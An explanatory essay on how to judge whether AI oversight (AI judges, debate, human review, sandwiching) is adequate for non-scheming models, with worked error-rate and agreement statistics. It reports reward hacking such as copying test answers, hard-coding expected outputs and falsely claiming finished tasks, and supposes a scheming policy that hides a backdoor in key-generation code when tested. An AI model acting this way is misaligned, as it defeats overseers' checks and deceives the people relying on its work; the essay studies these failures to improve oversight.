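# Acceptance criteria for AI oversight of models that are not scheming

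## Background: overseers, verdicts and models that do not scheme

AI oversight means checking an AI system's work to decide whether it is acceptable. The overseer may be a person, a second AI model, or a person with AI help. In experiments, researchers often call an AI overseer the judge. The model being checked is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from rewards. An oversight method is the whole procedure that leads to a verdict.

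### Why people struggle to check the work

The most obvious reason to use AI overseers is the volume of work to review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect AI to produce more than humans can review long before it produces anything that experts could not understand given enough time.

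People also stop reading what they are asked to approve. A coding agent, a model that runs commands on a computer as well as writing text, may ask its user for permission dozens of times in a session, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command partway through each coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its own automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But real users approved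 97% of prompts, by Anthropic's count. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, which is part of why people stop reading them.

For some work, attention would not be enough. Whether a program returns the right number is clear-cut, but experts can reasonably disagree about what a research paper's results imply. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task fuzzy when it has no clear evaluation criteria, and hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A task can be one without the other. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily. The worrying tasks are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Automatic checks help little with them, because an automatic reward that captures everything relevant gets harder to write as tasks become broader and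 more complex (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026).

Researchers disagree about whether checking is now harder than doing. Computer scientists have traditionally assumed that verifying a solution takes less work than finding one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, argues that coding agents have reversed this, because every test suite or grading model measures only a stand-in for what the user wanted. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues on OpenAI's code-review team, is closer to the traditional view. It reports that an automated reviewer could catch a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. Both could be right, because one bug is enough to reject a program, whereas approving it requires establishing that no important bug remains.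 OpenAI's test included only bugs that people had already found.

### What happens after the verdict

Training uses the verdict as a reward and adjusts the policy to make approved outputs more likely. A mistaken approval therefore does damage beyond the one output, and with enough training a policy can learn to exploit its judge's regular mistakes.

A verdict can also act as a filter, deciding which outputs go into a dataset or which a person should look at again. OpenAI's automated reviewer does the second. It comments on 36% of the code changes that Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote entirely by itself in the cloud, and authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker as a filter and as a training reward, because oversensitivity is acceptable in a training check, but developers who get too many false alarms will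 switch the reviewer off.

The third use is permission to act, where the verdict takes effect at once. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that controls what Codex may do outside its sandbox, the closed-off part of the computer in which it works freely. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 720 required access outside the sandbox. The judge refused 7 of these and approved the other 713, which did not need a person's approval first.

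### The oversight methods

Human feedback is the most familiar method. People rate a policy's outputs, or pick the better of two, and developers train the policy towards the outputs people preferred. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that these ratings are expensive and usually collected in an earlier batch. They may therefore be for outputs that the current policy would no longer produce.

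An AI judge is a second model that takes the human rater's place. It reads the task and the output, sometimes with a written list of criteria, and gives the verdict. This is cheap enough to run at scale, but AI judges have known biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers.

An AI-written critique lists possible flaws in an output, and the overseer decides which are real. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that such critiques helped people find more flaws in text summaries, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) recounts. Critic models also report flaws that don't exist, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes a setting that makes the search for bugs more thorough but also produces more imaginary bugs.

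In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, or one model proposes an answer and another says whether it agrees and why. The hope is that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone can recognise it once a model points it out. Results are mixed. Elasky and colleagues tested the proposer-and-critic form on programming and logic problems, using five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. It improved the verdicts in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

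Consultancy removes the opponent, so one model argues for an answer and the judge decides. Researchers introduced it as a baseline for debate, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in this situation. In some experiments the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would if the model argued for its own answer.

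Finally, developers can train a strong model on a weaker one's labels, a method known as weak-to-strong supervision. Some of the labels are wrong, and the developers hope that the stronger model learns the task without learning the mistakes. In experiments, the weaker model can stand in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are.

Companies already use human feedback and AI judges routinely, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI laboratory uses debate or a similar protocol in production. Laboratories do not publish everything they do, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none of them has tried.

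### The four outcomes of a verdict

Whatever the method, the overseer either approves or refuses an output. The output is either good or bad according to the ground truth, which is the best available answer obtained independently of the overseer. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | The output is good | The output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer approves it | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
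| The overseer refuses it | False rejection | Correct rejection |

These names avoid confusion, because papers differ on which outcome they call positive. Elasky and colleagues treat approval as the positive result, as does *The Verification Horizon*, so their false positive is a false acceptance, meaning a wrong answer that was approved. People who build monitors for bad behaviour usually treat a flag as the positive result. In *ImpossibleBench*, for example, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) test monitors that flag cheating, so a false positive is a false rejection, meaning honest work that was flagged.

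Trębacz and colleagues report a recall of 90.3% for their judge of agent actions on synthetic cases in which an overeager agent was about to do something harmful. Recall here is the share of those actions that the judge refused, so its false acceptance rate on them was 9.7%.

### Three ways to produce bad work

Suppose a policy has to write a function, `is_prime`, that checks whether a number is prime. A test file lists a dozen numbers with the right answers, and the overseer approves any function that passes the tests. The policy can get bad code approved in three ways.

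The policy can make an honest error even when it does the task as well as it can. The function looks for divisors of a number but stops one step too early, so it classifies the squares of primes, such as 9, 25 and 49, as prime. It handles every other number correctly. None of the dozen test numbers is the square of a prime, so the overseer approves.

Or it can reward hack, which means winning approval by exploiting the overseer's errors instead of doing the task well. Here the policy opens the test file, copies out the dozen answers and writes a function that returns them but gives no sensible output for any other number. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing tests as a proxy for working code, and this function satisfies only the proxy. A grading prompt in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives a workable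 definition for code: passing the tests "by means other than a correct general implementation". *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts reading the test file as a violation only if the agent acts on what it found, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with this function. They alter a test so that it requires 7 not to be prime, and they instruct the model to put the written specification ahead of the tests. A program that follows the specification now fails, so a model can pass only by cheating, for example by adding a line that returns "false" for 7. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated in 76% of cases on a harder set of tasks built in the same way from real software projects, but in only 2.9% of cases on a set of self-contained programming problems. A model's cheating rate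 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. Rogero reviews studies from 2025 and 2026 and finds that they disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often or less, so we cannot assume that the problem will go away as models improve.

A model can reward hack without planning to deceive anyone, even when it can tell that it is breaking the rules. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 was caught planning to return an answer that the scoring system had already computed. When asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Yet it had openly described the trick in comments in the code.

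The third possibility is scheming, in which the policy strategically behaves well under observation to pursue aims that its developers would reject. Suppose a company will use `is_prime` to generate encryption keys. A scheming policy writes a function that is right about every number except one very large one, chosen so that the policy can later break any key built on it. It leaves the trap out whenever the session looks like a test. Ordinary mistakes are not scheming, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search for real incidents, tells its graders not to count mundane errors and hallucinations. Bowkis and colleagues define a schemer as an agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and they state that a model outside this definition may still reward hack.

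A non-scheming model is not necessarily honest. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. This is deception in the everyday sense, but it does not require a hidden long-term aim. Some cases are hard to classify. In one of the tasks that Zhong and colleagues altered, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to move some software off an outdated setting, but the test checked for the outdated behaviour. The model satisfied the test and justified this as "backward compatibility", and an AI monitor accepted the explanation. The researchers could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

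Acceptance criteria specify which test results would show that an oversight method is good enough. The criteria here cover honest error and reward hacking but not scheming, because a scheming policy has a reason to behave differently once it thinks the test is over. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn against treating OpenAI's judge of agent actions as protection against scheming, since a model that hides its intent could still write a request that looks harmless.

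### A judge that was right 95% of the time

Suppose a laboratory has a policy that writes code, and the staff have good reason to think it does not scheme. They checked which of 1,000 finished programs worked, then tested an AI judge on the same programs. The judge gave the right verdict on 950. The staff would now like to read much less code, and perhaps train the next policy on the judge's verdicts.

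The laboratory needs to know more than the 95% figure before it relies on the judge. The 50 mistakes might all be working programs that the judge rejected, which would be a nuisance, or broken ones that it approved. The staff may also have misjudged some programs. The figure may not hold if the 1,000 programs were short exercises like `is_prime` and the policy now writes payment systems. It was also measured before anyone had trained a policy to win this judge's approval.

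## What it means to call oversight adequate

An oversight method is adequate when it is good enough for a stated model, range of tasks, use and period. "The judge is adequate" is an incomplete claim because it specifies none of these. A complete claim by the laboratory might be that, until the current policy is next retrained, this judge with this prompt is good enough to decide which of the policy's short programs a person should read.

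Suppose 200 of the laboratory's 1,000 test programs were broken, and the judge approved 20 of these and refused 30 of the 800 that worked, making 50 mistakes. Of the 790 programs it approved, about 2.5% were broken, and the staff decide that this rate is acceptable.

If a new model gets half of its programs wrong and the judge is just as good as before at telling broken programs from working ones, the judge approves about 531 out of 1,000 programs, and 50 of those (9.4%) are broken. The judge's accuracy falls only from 95% to 93%, but an approved program is nearly four times as likely to be broken as before.

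A change to the tasks could matter just as much. Payment software can fail because two systems have conflicting records of whether a transfer went through, and a test made of short exercises contains no bugs of that kind. What the judge's approval is used for also matters, because a colleague might catch a wrongly approved program the next day, but nobody can stop a wrongly approved command once it has run. If the laboratory switches to a cheaper version of the judge, the earlier result applies only to the old version. Because models, tasks and judges change, any finding of adequacy eventually goes out of date.

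### Locally adequate oversight

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt proposed calling oversight "locally adequate" for a particular model in a particular setting if it can identify which of the model's actions there would do harm, at least when the model knows they would. They would assess a programming assistant separately from a writing assistant because their likely failures and remedies differ. They also want developers to repeat the assessment in every setting where they use the model, so that nobody has to extrapolate between settings.

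The proviso about what the model knows makes their definition narrower than the one above. A policy that copies the expected answers out of a test file knows what it is doing, but one that writes an `is_prime` function that stops one step too early does not. An overseer who misses that bug could therefore still count as locally adequate, even though the laboratory cares about both failures.

To find out whether oversight is locally adequate, researchers need outputs they know are bad without relying on the overseer's verdict. The simplest way to find them is to check a sample more carefully than the overseer routinely can. Researchers can also ask for predictions about a past political crisis whose outcome they know, while giving the overseer only the information available at the time. In specialised fields, experts who know far more than the overseer can identify bad outputs.

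Such tests are informative only if the known failures are about as hard to spot as the failures that matter. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect this to be easier to arrange for flagrantly harmful actions than for answers that are less helpful than they could be. They were also considering models that might work against their overseers, so they wanted to know the worst behavior an overseer could miss. Staff can learn much more from a representative sample of a model's ordinary work when the model is not scheming.

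### Guarantees for the worst case

A worst-case guarantee must hold for any model that training could produce, so developers can rely on it without knowing which model they got. A single plausible failure invalidates it, even a rare one.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, deliberately works to this standard. In *My research methodology*, he describes thinking of a training method that might avoid "egregious misalignment", by which he means an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He then tries to think of a plausible story in which the method produces such an AI anyway. If he finds one, he rejects the method and looks for another.

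One of Christiano's examples is training on human feedback. An AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the plan whose video they would rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that the video looks excellent whatever is really happening. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but nothing he knows rules it out, and that is enough for him to keep looking for another method. He discarded a different failure story because it required a computer to simulate, in full detail, a world that contained the same computer, though a more complicated version survived.

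This method is quick because thinking of one failure takes less time than measuring how a system behaves. A solution that survived it would also not depend on guesses about what future AI will look like. Christiano gives himself a 25–50% chance of finding one. If he did, he would expect to have convincing arguments for it and some years of failed attempts to refute them, but not a proof.

The laboratory's judge fails this standard because it is easy to describe a policy that writes broken programs the judge approves. The staff already have 20 examples of such programs.

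In a research agenda from around 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger set a stricter standard for safety than for performance. For safety, training should have practically no route to a catastrophic model, such as a deceptive one. For performance, the best model that the safety checks allow should not be much worse than the best safe model that they exclude. A developer who follows these standards can accept some loss of performance, but not an occasional catastrophe.

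In his agenda, Hubinger proposed that an overseer check models for a property that rules out deception, since he did not expect it to recognize a deceptive model. Its verdicts would have to be reliable only for models that are not yet catastrophic. The plan works if a model always loses that property before it becomes deceptive, because the overseer can then intervene while the model is still honest. Hubinger's views have shifted since then.

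A middle course is to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophic output, rather than require a worst-case guarantee that it can never occur. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses ways to do this without first finding an input that triggers such an output.

### The argument for an empirical standard

An empirical standard asks how often the overseer is wrong and whether that is tolerable. The case for applying it to a non-scheming model has three premises:

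1. A non-scheming model does not choose its errors to avoid the test.
2. Error rates in a fair test therefore estimate error rates in use.
3. People can find and correct the remaining errors before they do irreparable harm.

People already treat most machines this way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that "Planes aren't trying to deceive you about when they will crash." An engineer can learn a lot from a thousand hours of test flights because the engine does not deliberately perform better during tests so that it can fail later.

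In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris explains that if an intelligent opponent is searching for a harmful action that the checkers will miss, it doesn't help that such actions are rare. Without an opponent, the risk depends on how common the bad cases are. His example is the training procedure, which might produce a dangerous model but is not optimizing for one. If half of the models it could find were safe, we would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The same reasoning applies to a policy's outputs, as long as nothing is steering them towards the overseer's blind spots.

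### Errors that training selects

Training can steer a policy toward errors the judge misses without anyone intending it. For example, a policy might make two kinds of mistake equally often. It miscounts the steps in a loop, which the judge catches nine times out of ten, and it omits the check for whether a user has permission to see a file, which the judge catches one time out of ten. At first the judge approves half of the faulty programs. Training on its verdicts discourages loop errors, because they rarely earn the reward, but does little to discourage permission errors. Once the loop errors are almost gone, the judge approves nearly 90% of the remaining faulty programs, even though it is no worse at spotting either kind of bug and the policy isn't trying to deceive anyone.

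The camera story in *My research methodology* is an extreme case of this, since the AI searches for highly rated videos and tampering happens to produce them. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith lists reward hacking and sycophancy (telling evaluators what they want to hear) among the problems to expect even from models that are not scheming. He adds that we often have good reason to believe a human colleague is trying to do good research, but similar evidence about an AI may be harder to get.

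The best reply is to test the judge again after training, using a ground truth that played no part in the rewards. Training favours errors that the judge misses, but not errors that an expert would miss when reading a random sample afterwards, unless the expert and the judge share blind spots. A competent expert will therefore find the permission errors at roughly their true rate, and the staff can see how much worse the judge has become. Researchers can measure the same effect by deliberately training a policy against a judge.

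But this protection weakens with repeated use. If the staff respond to every bad result by adjusting the training and testing again, they also select for policies that pass the expert's check. Sam Bowman acknowledges this in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), which proposes catching misaligned models with many largely independent checks. He thinks a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through if there are only two or three checks and some bad luck. With a full set of excellent checks, he finds it plausible that developers could go through thousands of rounds without making the checks much less reliable. These are guesses, and Bowman admits that they depend partly on how likely one thought misalignment was to begin with.

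### Tests that no longer match the work

A fair test samples the work that the policy will do, uses the same policy and judge, and compares the judge's verdicts with independent ground truth. Even a fair test gives only a rough estimate. The judge approved 20 of 200 broken programs, or 10%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could easily be between about 7% and 15%. Checking more programs would narrow this range, but it would not help if the policy then moved on to a different kind of work, such as payment software.

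When the tasks change, a system may do badly for a while, but developers can keep sampling new cases and retraining on them until it adapts. Christiano explains in *low stakes alignment* why this can be enough. If no small number of decisions matters very much, the system does little harm before it adapts. Developers then need to care only about average performance over a period much longer than retraining takes, and they do not have to foresee every new kind of task.

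However, someone still has to find out which of the new outputs were good, and for some work this may be impossible. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as by reading a string theory textbook for mistakes, and evaluating the process that produced it, such as by looking into who wrote the textbook. He is fairly optimistic about checking the outputs of empirical research, because experiments can show its predictions to be wrong, and of mathematics, because people are decent at checking proofs. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism or an overall strategy for making AI safe, because people reach a view by thinking and arguing and never find out whether it was right.

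The laboratory cannot run a fully fair test of conceptual work, so it has to rely on evidence about the process that produces the work. For an AI, this means studying how the model behaves on tasks that people can check, or examining its internals, and inferring how it will behave elsewhere. Carlsmith thinks this evidence can be valuable and that automated empirical research could greatly improve it. But the inference is still an extrapolation, and a model's error rate on programs is weak evidence of its error rate on safety strategies.

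### Harm that comes before the correction

The claim that people can correct errors in time has a precise version, also in *low stakes alignment*. A system makes *T* decisions. Let *ρ* be the most that any single decision can cost if the system decides well from then on, and let *k* be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain on what happened. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always pursues the right aims, within a constant multiple of

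*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

When the number of decisions quadruples, this bound only doubles, so the bound on average loss per decision halves. The bound is reassuring only if *ρ* × *k*, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this form for a well-behaved class of learning problems called convex problems. Neural networks are outside that class, so Christiano offers a heuristic argument for them, which he finds consistent with the experiments he knows of.

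Irreversible actions make *ρ* very large. If a coding agent deletes a customer's only database or publishes a private encryption key, the damage is done before anyone can retrain the agent. The best solution is to let the judge approve only changes that developers can undo, and to send permanent actions to a person or to a stricter check, with the strictness depending on how much harm a mistake would do. Human review is not a complete solution, because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused few of the dangerous commands.

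Christiano's derivation assumes a perfect objective, so that training rewards each decision for its true value. A judge that usually misses permission errors does not provide one, and retraining on its verdicts will not remove those errors, however many times it is repeated. Somebody has to find them another way first. Christiano sees a similar danger even when every big change takes thousands of small steps. If people cannot understand the steps, things can go badly wrong without any single decision looking like a disaster.

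The premise therefore holds for reversible work that somebody independently audits. It does not hold just because the policy gets retrained often.

### Who favours which standard

Bowman's proposal for Anthropic is the clearest example of the empirical approach. Developers would audit a model several times during training, using methods such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Bowman hypothesizes that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts, and that the resulting model will very likely be aligned. He says he is not certain of this, and that the approach largely means giving up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. He accepts this because he does not expect the theory to be ready in time.

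Bowman reports that, as of 2025, developers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence for testing than it sounds, because misalignment that escaped every test might also have gone unrecorded. He does not assume that models won't scheme, but he thinks half a dozen good checks would catch a schemer of roughly human-expert ability. He expects this approach to start failing with systems that reason much better than people.

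Carlsmith also favours empirical work, but his answer depends more on the task. He would start by automating alignment research that people can check by experiment, then use the results to improve evaluation of the rest. He also points out that checking research at the level of top human experts is substantially easier than checking research far beyond it, so an overseer adequate for the first could be hopeless at the second.

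Christiano is less opposed to this than his method might suggest. He wants theoretical and practical work to proceed in parallel, and in *My research methodology* he gives perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters. Most of these researchers could probably accept measured error rates for low-stakes work by a model they knew was not scheming. They disagree much more about how often anyone will be able to know that.

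### What the non-scheming condition does to the evidence

Error rates, audits and repeat tests are good evidence about an overseer if the model is not scheming, but they do not rule out scheming. A competent schemer would do honest work throughout the test, so staff would see the same good results either way. Training has a similar limitation. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Natural Schemers* that rewards given only under monitoring cannot distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only when watched.

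This limits what the laboratory can learn. Say the staff think there is a 10% chance that their policy is scheming. If a schemer would be just as likely as a non-schemer to pass the test, a pass should leave that estimate at 10%. Suppose the results also make them 95% sure that the judge is adequate if the policy is not scheming. This evidence then supports at most about 86% confidence in the judge (0.9 × 0.95). Checking many thousands more programs might bring the 95% close to 100%, but the total could never pass 90%. To go higher, they would need a reason to lower the 10% estimate, or evidence that the judge also works against a schemer.

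Experts disagree about how big the first number should be. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment, which is close to what Carlsmith calls scheming, is the default outcome, so he would presumably not readily accept the condition that a model is not scheming. *Scheming AIs* puts the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for models that pursue goals and understand their own situation. Carlsmith is worried because a very wide range of goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training might easily produce one of them. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour now will serve its aims later, and to keep checking whether it is time to act on those aims. Training may select against a model that spends effort on this. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were actively scheming.

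Developers may believe that their model is not scheming without being able to demonstrate it. In a hypothetical safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, Anthropic describes developers who might have circumstantial evidence or prior beliefs that their model is not strategically deceptive, but who cannot make a simple case for it. Studies of the model's behaviour and internal workings could help, although Carlsmith warns that a scheming model might distort the behavioural evidence and, if it could manipulate its own internal states, the internal evidence too. If developers cannot rule out scheming, their checks on the model's outputs have to be strong enough to catch deliberate sabotage. The figure of 20 missed programs out of 200 does not show whether checks can do this, because nobody had tried to hide those bugs.

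The condition also applies to one model at one time. If the staff later train the policy on the judge's verdicts, they will need to check again whether the policy schemes and remeasure the judge's errors.

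## Ground truth and agreement with experts

The accuracy of the laboratory's figures for its judge depends on how well the staff determined which programs worked. If they misjudged some of the 1,000 programs, they counted some of the judge's correct verdicts as mistakes and some of its mistakes as correct. They therefore need a ground truth that is more reliable than the judge.

### Where an independent answer can come from

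A program can sometimes check the result. For example, a computer can verify mathematical proofs step by step if they are written in the language Lean. The check takes little compute, gives the same answer every time, and is not affected by confident writing. But what the program checks may not be what people want. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a set of 68 problems with Lean-checked proofs, and notes that a proof which passes is sound only if somebody stated the problem correctly in Lean. Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. AI wrote 18 of the statements, and Epoch AI was still looking for experts to review them. The dozen tests for `is_prime` have the same weakness, because they contain no squares of primes.

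Experts who know more than the overseer, or who have much more time, can judge things that no program can, such as whether a conclusion follows from an experiment. But they are expensive, they disagree with each other, and they may share the overseer's mistakes. An AI overseer gets much of its knowledge from text that experts wrote, so it could easily repeat a false belief that is common in their field.

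Researchers can also withhold information from the overseer, for example by showing the overseer only a paper's abstract while the graders who supply the ground truth read the whole paper. This is cheap because the graders don't need to be specialists. But lacking time or a document is different from lacking understanding. An assistant can help a hurried reader by quoting the right paragraph, which the reader can look up and confirm, but pointing a layperson to the crucial line of a proof helps much less.

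Finally, ground truth may come from later outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or whether a program runs for a year without crashing. Nobody has to be an expert to read these results, but they may arrive after the laboratory has replaced both the policy and the judge. Luck also affects them, since good advice can turn out badly. Outcomes exist only for work that the overseer let through. If the judge rejects a program, nobody runs it, so false rejections stay hidden unless the staff deliberately run some of the rejected programs.

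### Sandwiching

All of these sources require someone or something that does better than the overseer, which becomes a problem when a model knows more than anyone available to check it. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed practising for this situation with people who already know less than a model does. For example, a model's medical knowledge might be "sandwiched" between that of most people and that of doctors. Researchers can test whether laypeople manage to get good medical advice from the model, because doctors can still check the advice.

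An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another.
2. The less capable group tries to get reliable work from the model, using any AI help it likes but nothing from the experts.
3. The group stops when it is convinced that the work is good.
4. The experts grade the work.

If the work is bad, the researchers change the oversight method and start again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can use it where no experts exist to grade the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people who speak only English or only French train a translation model. She agreed with a commenter that the training should use no data from the experts, since the method might otherwise work because of the experts' knowledge.

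Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a small, simplified version. Two groups of five people answered multiple-choice questions. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes, then another 100 alone. One group answered specialised exam questions from a collection called MMLU. The other answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words from a collection called QuALITY, with five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

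| Share of answers that were correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone, which was the main thing the experiment tested. Their sensible habits included asking for a quotation and searching the story for it, and asking about each option in a new conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

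The participants still fell well short of the experts and often didn't know when they were wrong. The combined vote had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the exam questions, but was right on only 81% of those. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims from the assistant because the claims sounded plausible and the participants couldn't check them.

The experiment also departed from Cotra's design in ways that make it weaker evidence. No experts took part, because the researchers graded responses with answer keys, and the 90% in the table is the exam collection creators' guess at how a committee of experts would score. Participants saw the correct answer after every question. This barely improved their scores over time, but it showed them which strategies worked, which a real overseer would have to learn without an answer key. The researchers also dropped one person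 from each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% alone and so did not need the model. That reason is fair, but excluding strong participants makes it harder to notice when AI assistance doesn't improve scores. The assistant was a 2022 model, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

### Whether the two gaps are alike

Sandwiching relies on an analogy between two gaps, one between non-experts and experts and the other between experts and the truth. If the analogy holds, a method that helps non-experts reach expert-level verdicts should also help experts reach better verdicts than they would unaided. The experiment tests whether the method closes the first gap, but we want to know whether it closes the second.

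One objection is that the gaps may differ in size and in kind. Nobody knows how unskilled the non-experts must be to make the gaps the same size. A layperson who gets an exam question wrong usually lacks something that is in a textbook, and an honest assistant can supply it. But when a whole field relies on a false assumption, no textbook contains the correction, and an assistant trained on the field's writings may repeat the assumption. Another commenter on Cotra's post points out that people mostly agree on the standards for judging medical advice. Success on medical advice would tell us little about tasks whose standards are in dispute.

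One reply is to test equally skilled overseers in a better-understood field, so that the laboratory doesn't have to guess how unskilled the overseers should be. Suppose the laboratory wants its best researchers to oversee AI work on a new and poorly understood problem. It can test the same model and oversight method by having equally skilled researchers oversee work of similar difficulty in a field that people have studied for decades. The overseers work without access to the field's known answers, and the staff use those answers afterwards to grade them.

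Testing oversight in a mature field shows how well it will work in a new one only if the two fields are alike in the ways that affect how the model and its overseers behave. One likely difference is that the model read the mature field's settled answers during training, so it may recall answers in the test that it would have to work out in the new field. Its errors could then be rarer or easier to spot in the test. New, unpublished results would be better test material, but there are fewer of them.

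Cotra's second reply is that if the same tools have worked in several fields, and for overseers at several skill levels, there is no particular reason for them to fail when a model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This is reasonable for a small step, especially if the model isn't scheming, but it justifies much less confidence in the tools once a model is far beyond every expert.

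### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers usually report how often the overseer agreed with the experts' answers. This rate can be quite different from the overseer's accuracy.

If experts answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and an overseer agrees with them on 90 of the 100, the overseer's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Because each question has only two possible answers, the overseer is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong expert answer. Its accuracy therefore depends on how many of the ten disagreements fall on questions the experts got wrong.

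| | Disagreements all on the experts' mistakes | Disagreements all on questions the experts got right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 80 |
| Overseer right, experts wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Overseer wrong, experts right | 0 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Overseer's accuracy | 100% | 80% |

In the left-hand column, the overseer corrects all ten of the experts' mistakes. In the right-hand column, it repeats them and adds ten of its own. The overseer agrees with the experts 90% of the time in both columns, so without more information its accuracy could be anywhere between 80% and 100%.

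It might seem natural to assume that the overseer and the experts make mistakes independently. Let *a* be the overseer's accuracy. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.9

The only solution is *a* = 1, so the overseer is always right. Any independent mistakes would bring its agreement with the experts below 90%. An overseer that was right 90% of the time would agree with them on only 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

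Ranking overseers by their agreement with experts can put a less accurate overseer above a more accurate one. Suppose experts answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. An overseer with 80% accuracy that repeats all the experts' mistakes agrees with them 90% of the time, while one with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes agrees 82% of the time. In practice, mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since some questions are hard for everyone and developers often train AI judges on expert labels. A very high agreement rate with fallible experts is therefore a reason to look for shared mistakes.

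To find mistakes that they share with the judge, the staff have to recheck some of the cases where they and the judge agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements can only improve the judge's score, because any staff mistake it reveals is a case the judge got right. In the laboratory's test, the staff and the judge both accepted 770 programs. Suppose 20 of these were broken. The judge would then have approved 40 of 220 broken programs, so its false acceptance rate would be 18% instead of 10%, although its overall accuracy would fall only from 95% to 93%. If the staff carefully rechecked a random 100 of the 770, they would find two or three of the broken programs on average, which is enough to show that they and the judge share some mistakes.

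### Agreement by luck

Some agreement happens by luck. Since 80% of the laboratory's programs worked, a judge that approved everything without reading it would agree with the staff 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this. If *o* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement we would expect from two people who gave the same proportions of each verdict at random, then

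*κ* = (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that approves everything gets 0. For the laboratory's real judge, which approved 79% of the programs, the agreement expected by chance, *c*, is 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.21, or about 0.67, and *κ* is about 0.85.

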